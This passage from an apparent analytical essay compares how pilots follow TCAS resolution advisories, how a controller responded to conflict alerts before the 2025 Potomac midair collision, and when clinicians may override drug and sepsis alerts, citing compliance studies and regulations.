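European law imposes the same duties, and the UK CAA publishes Britain's copy of that law. Pilots must also follow any change to the RA promptly, depart from their cleared path no more than necessary and return to it once the conflict is over. They must tell the controller about the deviation as soon as their workload allows. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that they are clear of conflict.

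The safety exception is narrow. ICAO gives stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over a resolution advisory (RA). EUROCONTROL advises pilots at their maximum altitude not to assume that they cannot climb, because they can usually trade some speed for height. If a turn prevents them from reaching the required vertical speed, they should stop turning. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises pilots to abandon a landing if they receive an RA to climb.

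The exception applies only to the duty to follow the RA. Read literally, the ban on opposite manoeuvres has no exception, even though a pilot recovering from a stall might have to lose height during a climb RA. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* gives the pilot some leeway here, because the pilot-in-command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. But this general duty would be a weak defence for a pilot who went against an RA simply because they preferred the controller's plan.

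American pilots have a wider exception. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) states that they may decline an RA if following it would jeopardise safety, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can ensure safe separation. The British notice of 2002 contained a similar exception for pilots who could see the other aircraft and decided they did not need to deviate.

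European regulators have since moved away from this. *Mandatory Adherence to TCAS RA*, published by the Swiss regulator FOCA, describes the concern that crews might read existing guidance as permission to disregard a resolution advisory (RA) because of what they could see. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2013), asked for flight manuals to give no weight to visual sightings that contradict an RA.

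The European approach seems better for airliners. The aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the RA, especially at night, and it may be about to change course because of its own RA. Following an unnecessary RA usually moves an aircraft by no more than a few hundred feet, while a mistaken refusal could kill everyone on both aircraft. It therefore makes sense to follow every RA, even if very few prevent a collision.

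### How quickly must the pilot respond?

TCAS II assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A climb or descend RA normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Since gravity is about 32.2 feet per second squared, an aircraft in level flight needs:

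25 / (0.25 × 32.2) ≈ 3.1 seconds

Adding the reaction time gives 8.1 seconds, so a strict check at eight seconds would fail a pilot who made exactly the response the system is designed for. If the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute when it received a climb RA, it would need twice the change in vertical speed and 11.2 seconds in total.

Further delay reduces the margin. If an RA arrives 25 seconds before the closest point, the expected response from level flight changes the aircraft's altitude by about 460 feet by that point. If the pilot starts five seconds later than expected, the change is about 335 feet. When TCAS II strengthens or reverses an RA, the pilot must start responding within two and a half seconds and accelerate harder, at a third of g.

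### How often do pilots comply?

The most detailed European figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski's (2022) radar study for EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used twelve months of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours, and found 1,256 first RAs, or about one for every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years.

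The researchers examined the 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these, because the radar messages did not include the vertical speeds that the pilots had to avoid. They judged the rest in two ways. Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds. Method B allowed for the five-second reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began. These were the results after eight seconds:

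| Response | Method A (1,032 RAs) | Method B (894 RAs) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

After twelve seconds, 55% of pilots were following the RA under Method A and 54% under Method B. The extra four seconds removed most of the difference between the methods, as expected from the timing calculation.

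The two figures for opposite responses differ because Method A is based on which way the aircraft is moving, while Method B is based on whether the pilot changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction. Level-off RAs accounted for 315 of Method A's 348 opposite responses. Many of these aircraft had been climbing or descending fast, often at more than 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute who responded to a level-off RA exactly as TCAS II assumes would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, and Method A could count that as an opposite response.

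This matters because the 34% figure has spread widely. The international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA) told their members in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% of RAs led to manoeuvres in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reported a similar figure from the study's first edition, which did not yet include Method B. Michalski and Drozdowski now think Method A may overcount opposite responses, but they want data recorded on board aircraft to confirm this.

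The results for climb and descend RAs are harder to dismiss. Even under the more lenient Method B, pilots followed only 30% of climb RAs and 34% of descend RAs after eight seconds, and made no measurable response to almost a quarter. The figures were no better at twelve seconds. Compliance was especially low in level aircraft, where pilots followed two of 22 climb RAs and none of 16 descend RAs. When TCAS II later changed an RA to one that required a climb or descent, pilots followed nine of 29 under Method A. These small samples make the results quite uncertain, but they include the situations in which a prompt response matters most.

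American estimates are higher. Londner and Moss cite an earlier radar study that put compliance at 41% for climb RAs and 59% for descend RAs, and an older European estimate of 59% for the two types together. However, the American research uses an easier test, so its higher figures are not evidence that American pilots respond better. Londner and Moss counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within fifteen seconds, and they note that earlier work had used the same definition.

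Some aircraft cannot receive resolution advisories (RAs). In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 that spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS II set to give only traffic advisories. In most of these cases, the crew had probably selected the wrong mode. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS II was out of service, switched off or not installed. European rules generally let an aircraft fly for up to ten days with a broken system, although Germany allows only three.

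### Does poor compliance bring aircraft closer together?

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point. They included only encounters in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, and neither aircraft had a second RA to complicate the result.

Under Method B, pilots who followed a climb RA passed an average of 625 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet for those who did not respond. For descend RAs, the averages were 393 and 250 feet. In the closest case, a pilot did not respond to a climb RA and the two aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically.

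This pattern is what we would expect if RAs work, but the first comparison includes only two pilots who complied and 17 who did not respond. For level-off RAs, compliance was sometimes associated with less separation. Under Method A, aircraft that responded in the "opposite" way to a level-off RA while climbing passed an average of 872 feet apart, compared with 615 feet for those that followed it. Many of these aircraft were already due to level off 1,000 feet apart, so the RA may have had little effect on the final distance.

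Standard simulations assume that pilots are equally likely to respond to a warning in every encounter. Londner and Moss used 80,955 American encounters to model how that likelihood varies with the situation. When they applied their model to dangerous encounters, they found that standard simulations may underestimate the risk of collision, because pilots may be less likely to respond in some of those encounters.

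### Why do pilots not follow a binding rule?

According to the 2025 guide, pilots still do not always follow RAs. EUROCONTROL says pilots ignore an RA or do the opposite mainly because they misunderstand the display or the spoken instruction, give priority to the controller, or make their own avoidance manoeuvre. The European radar study did not investigate pilots' reasons.

One likely cause is that many RAs seem unnecessary. About two-thirds of those in the European study were level-off RAs, which typically occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned height while another is at the next level. TCAS II has no information that the autopilot is about to level off, so it calculates that the aircraft may collide. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American RAs occurred when aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, and 12% during approaches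 to parallel runways.

Under international standards, an RA above about 10,000 feet is a nuisance unless, without TCAS, the two aircraft would at some point have been both less than two nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 750 feet apart vertically. Pilots can't establish this during the RA, so a pilot who dismisses one as a nuisance is making a prediction that investigators can check only afterwards, using recordings from both aircraft.

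Alert fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. The nurses in Bonafide's study heard needless alarms throughout their work, while many pilots may go years without an RA. Pilots may learn from colleagues that level-off RAs are usually harmless, or know they are about to level off anyway.

Fewer nuisance RAs would still help. The UK CAA's *GM7 SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* advises pilots who know of traffic at the next level to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet, unless a controller instructs otherwise. FlightGlobal reports that IFATCA also wants controllers not to make pilots hold a particular vertical speed all the way to their assigned level unless necessary.

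Under Method A, pilots followed only 14% of climb RAs above about 29,000 feet, compared with 27% below 3,000 feet, though the low-altitude group contained just 11 cases. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that poor compliance at high altitude contradicts the common explanation that pilots disregard RAs because they can see the other aircraft, which is more likely at low altitude. Removing the American exception might therefore improve compliance less than its critics hope.

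Poor training could explain failures at any height. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* attributes several problems during the introduction of these systems to deficient crew training. RAs are also rare, sudden and stressful, so pilots get little practice outside a simulator. Under Method B, airline pilots followed 59% of RAs and business-jet pilots 40%. Differences in training might explain this gap, but so might differences in aircraft, routes and cockpit equipment. IFALPA and IFATCA recommend regular refresher training for both pilots and controllers, and airlines can use flight-data monitoring to check whether it works.

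### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

A pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and follow a resolution advisory (RA) by hand unless the aircraft has an automatic function like the one from Airbus. With that function, the pilot can leave the autopilot on or fly manually with guidance from the instruments. Airbus has fitted it to all A350s and A380s, to A330s built since April 2012 and to A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and 31% of the A320 family were flying with it enabled.

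The specification allows three combinations of delay and acceleration: three seconds and 0.15g, four seconds and 0.20g, or five seconds and 0.25g. With any of these, an aircraft in level flight reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute in about eight seconds. The autopilot therefore need not respond faster than TCAS II assumes a pilot will. Its advantage is that it should respond this way every time, while the radar data suggest that many pilots do not.

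Automation has a possible weakness when TCAS II strengthens or reverses an RA. Pilots are supposed to react to these changes within two and a half seconds and accelerate at a third of g, but the autopilot's slower limits apply to every RA. An autopilot that responded as slowly as those limits allow would be slower than the standard for pilots. It might still do better than many pilots, since those in the European study followed few of these RAs.

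Airbus has a separate function that prevents many level-off RAs. After a traffic advisory, it slows the aircraft's climb or descent as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude. If a controller has assigned a particular vertical speed, the pilots may have to intervene to maintain it.

There is still little operational evidence that automatic responses improve compliance. Under Method B, pilots of the A320 family followed 61% of RAs, compared with 72% for Embraer regional jets, but the study did not separate Airbuses with the automatic function from those without it. Automation is still the most promising remedy, because it does not depend on a pilot's first reaction to an event that may happen once in ten years. However, it will take time to reach older aircraft, and Airbus's function does not help the business jets in which compliance was among the lowest.

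## What counts as an adequate response when an air traffic controller gets a conflict alert?

A controller who gets a conflict alert must find out at once why it sounded. If two aircraft are dangerously close, the controller must then warn the pilots by radio and tell them where the other aircraft is and, if possible, how to avoid it. Before the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on the two aircraft, a controller spoke to one crew within seconds of the alert but left out most of this information.

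### From conflict alert to safety alert

A conflict alert is a signal from the radar computer to the controller, while a safety alert is a spoken warning from the controller to a pilot. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington collision by America's accident investigators, the NTSB, describes how the airport's conflict alerts work. The controller hears a sound, "CA" flashes beside both aircraft on the radar display, and the aircraft appear in a list on the screen. Three calculations can trigger the alert. Some predict where the aircraft are going and others use their current positions, but the controller gets the same signal in every case.

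Controllers in the United States work under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Order JO 7110.65. Its *Section 14. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* requires them to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert "without delay" and take appropriate action. A controller may therefore decide that an alert needs no further response, but only after evaluating it. A controller who suppresses an alert acknowledges it and indicates that they have taken, or will take, appropriate action. This is a stronger commitment than a nurse makes by acknowledging a sepsis alert.

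The duty to warn pilots comes from another part of the order, the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*. It gives first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and lets controllers use their judgment to prioritize other tasks. Controllers must issue a safety alert immediately if they know of an aircraft that they judge to be unsafely close to another. They may stop repeating the alert once the pilot reports taking action.

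The standard wording begins with "traffic alert" and the aircraft's call sign, then gives the position of the other aircraft. If a manoeuvre is feasible, the controller also advises a turn, climb or descent, ending with the word "immediately". In the order's example, the controller tells the pilot of a small aircraft that there is traffic one mile straight ahead and advises an immediate left turn. The controller must give the warning even if no manoeuvre is feasible.

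According to a note in the order, workload, traffic and the time available affect whether a controller could reasonably have noticed the danger. Overload can therefore excuse a failure to notice a conflict. But once the controller has recognised it, issuing the safety alert comes before almost everything else.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a night evaluation flight for one of its pilots. An instructor beside her handled the radio. A PSA Airlines regional jet was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, because aircraft were waiting to take off from runway 1. The new approach crossed the helicopter's route.

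The controller was relying on visual separation, in which one pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Visual separation has no minimum distance. Without it, the controller would have had to keep these two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically.

The NTSB reconstructed the final two minutes from radar data and recordings:

| Time before impact | Event |
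|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet, which is 6.5 nautical miles away and "circling" to runway 33. Interference hides the word "circling" from the helicopter's crew. The instructor reports the traffic in sight and requests visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 26 s | The conflict alert begins. |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight. |
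| 19 s | The jet's collision-avoidance system announces "Traffic. Traffic." |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of the instruction. |
| 15 s | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and again requests visual separation. The controller approves. |
| 7 s | The conflict alert stops. It restarts at about the moment of impact. |
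| 6 s | The instructor tells the helicopter's pilot to move left. |
| 5 s | Another airliner calls the tower, and the controller turns to it. |
| 1 s | The jet's pilots pull back on the controls. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet. |

The controller questioned the helicopter less than two seconds after the alert is first audible on the tower recording. But the alert had actually started about six seconds before he responded, according to testimony from the Board's chairwoman, Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. He was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when it began.

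Six seconds is still fast compared with the results of a study Homendy cites, in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds, on average, to detect various abnormal events. The alert may not have prompted this controller's response, since the controller recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic.

### Why the response was inadequate

The Board concluded in Finding 23 that a standard safety alert to either crew, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to manoeuvre, could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision. It said in its analysis that alerting both crews was the most appropriate action.

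The controller asked the helicopter crew about the jet without saying where it was. The instructor probably thought the controller meant one of the aircraft lined up for runway 1, to the helicopter's right. In the previous year, only 5–7% of aircraft landing from the south had used runway 33. The jet was to the instructor's left, outside the view of his night-vision goggles when he looked straight ahead. A clock position, such as "ten o'clock", would have told him where to look.

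The instructor's "yes" was also weak evidence that he had seen the jet. Another Army instructor told investigators that, to avoid a possible wait, he had sometimes requested visual separation before seeing the traffic, when he knew where it was and expected to see it 15 to 20 seconds later. According to the Board's analysis in Homendy's testimony, the accident instructor had not positively identified the jet at the first call and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Asking him again did little to expose the mistake.

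The controller instructed the crew to "pass behind", but another transmission blocked his and they did not hear the instruction. He had no equipment that could detect the blocked transmission. The instructor's reply did not repeat the instruction, which was a possible clue that he had missed it. Even if the instructor had heard it, he would have needed to know which jet to pass behind.

The controller did not warn the jet's crew. They could hear what he said to the helicopter, and his approval of visual separation may have reassured them that the helicopter's crew could see them. They were too low to receive a resolution advisory (RA), and they could not manoeuvre on their traffic advisory alone.

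A rough calculation suggests that 20 seconds was enough time for the controller to help. Suppose the controller had taken four seconds to tell the jet to climb, and its pilots had then changed their vertical speed by 1,500 feet per minute, with the five-second delay and acceleration that TCAS II assumes. The jet would have been about 235 feet above its original path at the time of the collision. This supports the Board's view that a safety alert could have worked, but it does not prove that the pilots would have escaped, because it assumes a prompt response from two busy pilots close to landing.

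The controller's best defence is that the helicopter's crew had twice accepted responsibility for avoiding the jet. But in bulletins from 2022 and 2023, the FAA had told controllers that "see and avoid" did not relieve them of the duty to issue instructions and safety alerts. Under visual separation, he could let the aircraft come closer than usual, but he still had to correct a collision course once he had recognised it.

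The Board also explains why the controller may have asked whether the pilot could see the jet instead of issuing a safety alert. A safety alert takes more mental effort because the controller must work out a clock position, a distance and a safe manoeuvre. It is the better response, but it is harder to give when a controller is already overloaded. The Board recommended annual practice with realistic scenarios, partly because automatic skills require less attention. Such practice seems more useful than telling controllers to respond faster.

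### Too much traffic and too many alerts

The controller was doing two jobs, one for airplanes and one for helicopters. The tower had combined them at 15:40, although under its procedures they should normally be separate until 21:30 on weekdays. Enough staff were on duty to separate them.

About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for twelve aircraft. If the positions had been separate, a colleague would have handled the five helicopters, leaving him with seven airplanes. He spent 72 seconds of the last two minutes speaking or listening to aircraft. The Board found that combining the positions had reduced his awareness of the traffic, and that the tower should have separated them. It concluded only that the helicopter "might have received" a more timely and effective advisory if they had been separate.

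The controller later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He had considered asking for help, but a helicopter then left the airspace. The procedures did not tell controllers how or when to ask for relief.

Two other people could have helped. An assistant controller was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down information about the helicopters, which the Board found she should have left until traffic was lighter. The supervisor had been supervising for more than two hours without a break and did not recall the conflict alert. The Board concluded he was probably less alert because of the long stint and complacency. Breaks were mandatory for controllers but not for supervisors.

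Conflict alerts were common at this tower. They could be heard in 18 of the controller's transmissions during the half hour before the collision, though a single alert could continue through several transmissions. Radar replay for the last 18 minutes showed five separate alerts, or nearly three every ten minutes. That rate would be poor by the process-industry benchmarks, but a controller may need only a glance to recognise a harmless alert.

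Many of these alerts were harmless. Controllers reported alerts for aircraft that were flying apart and alerts that continued after they had dealt with the problem. Homendy cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 conflict alerts from 22 American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts around airports, and no operational errors resulted. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert began. The study estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisances.

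If so, between one in five and one in eight alerts was useful. That rate justifies checking every alert, because a check takes seconds and a missed conflict can kill everyone on two aircraft. It is too low to justify telling pilots to manoeuvre after every alert, since doing so could create new conflicts in crowded airspace. The FAA's requirement that controllers evaluate each alert and then warn pilots if necessary is well suited to this rate.

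In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, Wilson (2026) called desensitisation to conflict alerts "a concern" at the tower. There is little evidence that desensitisation slowed the controller, who responded soon after finishing another exchange. It might help explain why the supervisor did not remember the alert, though his long time on duty might too.

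The Board was also concerned that the system presents all conflicts the same way, regardless of severity. It concluded that clearer signals would reduce controllers' mental effort and probably speed up their response to the most critical alerts. It recommended that the FAA grade alerts by severity and then train controllers on the new system. An FAA manager told the Board's hearing that the software could already use different colours or sounds for the three calculations. This would be a start, but the type of calculation does not necessarily show how dangerous a conflict is.

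Better grading might have saved this controller a few seconds, but it would not have supplied the missing position or instruction. A display showing the jet's clock position from the helicopter might have helped him more.

### Why the Board placed the cause on the system

The Board's statement of probable cause includes the missing safety alerts, which the Board attributes to the tower team's high workload and the lack of a way to assess risks as they arose. But the statement begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on warnings. The Board also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

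Strong evidence supports this emphasis. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet along the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33. Allowable errors in the helicopter's altimeter could exceed 100 feet, so a crew could follow its instruments and still fly into the path of a landing jet. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights on this part of the route and found that 260 exceeded the height limit at some point.

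The FAA also had years of warnings. Its data showed 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 500 feet of each other. After a near miss in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither. All of these dangers would have remained if a different controller had been on duty that night.

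The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) interprets the workload finding as a criticism of conditions at the airport rather than of any individual controller. That is a fair reading of the probable cause, but the detailed findings identify things that the controller, his assistant and the supervisor should have done differently.

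The recommendations do not bind the FAA. In response to two urgent ones that the Board issued in March 2025, it closed the dangerous part of the helicopter route that month. In January 2026, it published an interim rule restricting the use of runway 33 while helicopters are nearby. These measures reduce the number of conflicts that a controller has to catch but do not change how the alert presents them.

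### The civil suits

The US government admitted liability in December 2025, in its answer to the first lawsuit, brought by a passenger's family. It accepted that it had breached its duty of care and thereby caused the collision. Both the controller and the helicopter's crew were federal employees. The government conceded that the controller had not followed the rules on visual separation and that the helicopter's pilots had failed to see and avoid the jet.

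Those rules require a controller to tell the second crew about the first aircraft when their courses converge, but the controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. The admission therefore covers a failure that began well before the conflict alert. The admission did not settle how much compensation the families should receive or whether the airlines shared the blame. American Airlines, which sold the flight, and PSA Airlines had asked the court to dismiss the claims against them.

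## When may a clinician override an alert, and how fast must one respond?

A clinician may override most alerts for a reason that fits the particular patient. The main American hospital standard on alarms does not set a response time in minutes, so any deadline usually comes from the hospital's own policy.

This is much more freedom than a pilot has with a resolution advisory (RA). Clinicians usually have minutes or hours to decide, and they can examine the patient, while the software has only the readings and notes in the record. Clinicians don't always use this freedom well, but an attempt to take most of it away also put patients at risk.

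### What a hospital's alarm policy must cover

The Joint Commission, a private body, inspects and accredits many American hospitals. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, include a standard on clinical alarms, NPG.01.05.01, which requires a hospital to identify its most important alarm signals. In choosing them, the hospital must consider the views of its medical staff and departments, the risk to patients if an alarm malfunctions or goes unanswered, and whether the signal is needed or only adds to noise and alert fatigue. It must also consider its own past incidents and published guidelines.

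The hospital must then write policies for the alarms on its list, but it decides most of their content:

| The policy must cover | The hospital decides |
|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate settings | The settings themselves |
| When staff may disable an alarm or change its limits | Which circumstances justify it |
| Who may set the limits, change them or turn them off | Whether that is a nurse, a doctor or someone else |
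| Monitoring and responding to alarms | Who responds, what they do and how quickly |
| Checks that each alarm is set accurately, works and can be noticed | How often to check |

The Joint Commission does require a time limit for reporting critical test results, such as a dangerously high potassium level. Each hospital chooses its own limit, but must put it in writing and evaluate how promptly staff report these results.

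It would be reasonable to require each hospital to set time limits for responding to its most important alarms, as it already must for critical test results. A single national limit would make little sense, because a loose electrode can wait but a lethal heart rhythm needs a response within seconds.

The alarm standard does not mention predictive software or drug-order warnings, so a hospital might leave a sepsis alert off its list. Another standard, NPG.01.05.02, fits such an alert better, since it requires written criteria for the early signs that a patient is getting worse and for the action staff should take. The invented nurse's forty minutes might not have broken any rule if her hospital had written only "assess promptly", but if it had written "within fifteen minutes", it would have had to explain why its staff missed its own limit.

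Bernstein (2026), a Joint Commission surveyor, explains in *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* that the organisation's goals for medical equipment are requirements during an inspection but do not come from the federal conditions for taking part in Medicare. The alarm standard is in the same set of goals and probably has the same status. If so, a hospital that breaks it risks problems with its accreditation but does not in itself break a federal rule by doing so. The Joint Commission also applies the standard to critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and rural.

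Some hospitals have introduced alerts without telling nurses how quickly to respond. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began using BioButton, a sensor on the patient's chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, recalls that when nurses asked how fast they should answer its alerts, managers had few clear answers. The alerts also flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics, so nurses had little to act on. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

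A strict policy can also take nurses away from patients who need them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false, and says the checks take nurses from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions. If half of the alerts are true, each is well worth checking, since that is a higher share than the 38% for TREWS, the American sepsis system. But the policy works only if the hospital has enough nurses to check every alert.

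### How often do clinicians override drug alerts?

Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record. It warns the doctor if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug, already takes a similar one, takes another drug that interacts with it, or has kidneys too weak to clear the usual dose. The doctor can normally dismiss the warning and continue with the order.

Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 medication-related alerts from about two million outpatient orders, or roughly one alert for every thirteen orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of them (53%), according to HealthExec. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, which summarizes the study, reports that 53% of those overrides were appropriate. Together, these figures imply that about one alert in four ended in an inappropriate override.

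The share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Reviewers judged 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but only 12% for alerts about patients' kidneys. Clinicians overrode 78% of the kidney alerts, so about 69% of all kidney alerts ended in an inappropriate override.

A likely reason is that doctors and software have different information. An allergy entry may be years old, and the patient can tell the doctor that they have since taken the drug without trouble. A doctor can't judge kidney function by talking to or looking at the patient, but software can work it out from a blood test. A hospital therefore has good reason to make kidney alerts harder to dismiss than allergy alerts, and to remove many of the allergy alerts altogether.

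Warnings about drug interactions fall between the two. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 of them in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, yet clinicians accepted only 40% of the rest. Reviewers then examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate.

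So even the clinicians who overrode most often were usually right. Of the other 158 overrides, more than a quarter put the patient at risk of low blood pressure, 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction) and 26 at risk of heart damage. These were risks, not recorded injuries, but an override can lead to a death, as it did when RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from a dispensing cabinet.

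A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that doctors are careless, and it may not even mean that they disagree with the alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason they gave was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of the overrides, then, the doctor kept the drug but promised to take the precaution that the alert advised.

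These reasons are weak because they are only promises. A reviewer who reads "will monitor" can't tell whether anyone ordered the blood test, and a doctor can also pick that option because it is the quickest way to close the window. "Has taken both drugs since March, potassium normal on Monday" is a much better reason, because a colleague can check it and see that the doctor was thinking about this patient. Doctors will not type that much for every alert if there are dozens a day. A practical alternative is for the software to offer an order for the blood test when the doctor chooses "will monitor".

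### When a hospital almost removed the choice

A hospital could stop doctors from overriding important warnings. Strom and colleagues tested this in Philadelphia with warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Before the test, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together.

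In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial, which the team first published in 2010. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to a new block or to the usual phone calls. The block stopped the order and displayed a message that prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times. Otherwise, the block was close to a hard one, because clinicians could not complete the order without another person's help.

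The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 57% of the 194 blocks succeeded, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the other group where the same order would have triggered a block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

But four of the 52 patients affected by the blocks had delayed or missed treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. According to Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, the delays harmed no patients.

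The ethics board had originally questioned the trial because it was sure the block would work and thought it might be unethical to leave half of the clinicians without it.

The measure of success was part of the problem. It counted a doctor's failure to reorder an antibiotic within ten minutes as a good result, even if the patient needed the drug and waited three days for it. Any hospital that judges its alerts by how often doctors obey them will make the same mistake.

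The wording of the message may also have contributed. It told doctors who urgently needed the antibiotic to call the pharmacy, and those who wanted warfarin to stop the antibiotic first. It gave no instructions for a patient who needed both drugs.

The trial is a good argument against removing discretion, but it does not show that the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. Preventing a few haemorrhages could have outweighed four delays that injured no one. The trial also tested a block that left the clinician to find a way around it. A block that connected the doctor directly to a pharmacist might have caused fewer delays.

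The hospitals went back to phone calls. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain patients who have HIV. A true hard block is therefore difficult to defend for this combination. It makes more sense for orders no patient could ever need, such as a dose that would kill anyone.

### Does a faster response to a sepsis alert save lives?

A drug-order alert interrupts a doctor who is already at the screen making a decision. A sepsis alert has to bring someone to the patient, so speed matters more. The usual argument is that earlier alerts lead to earlier antibiotics, and earlier antibiotics to fewer deaths. Both steps are plausible, but the evidence that earlier alerts reduce deaths is weaker than the evidence for either step.

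The best-known evidence in favour comes from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians eventually entered an evaluation for 89% of its alerts. Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours did better than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits the system with fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter organ failure and more timely antibiotics.

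That commentary calls the study a trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a quick or slow response. A ward with enough nurses may confirm alerts quickly and also give better care in other ways. A patient with obvious sepsis may get a quick confirmation, while a patient with several other illnesses may wait longer and be more likely to die regardless of the delay. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but the records don't show how busy the nurse was or how confusing the case looked.

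The comparison also mixes speed with agreement. If a doctor examined a patient ten minutes after the alert and wrongly ruled out sepsis, the patient would be in the group without prompt confirmation despite the quick response. Some of the difference in deaths may therefore come from correct diagnosis rather than speed. The study is not enough to justify a rule that clinicians must click a button within three hours.

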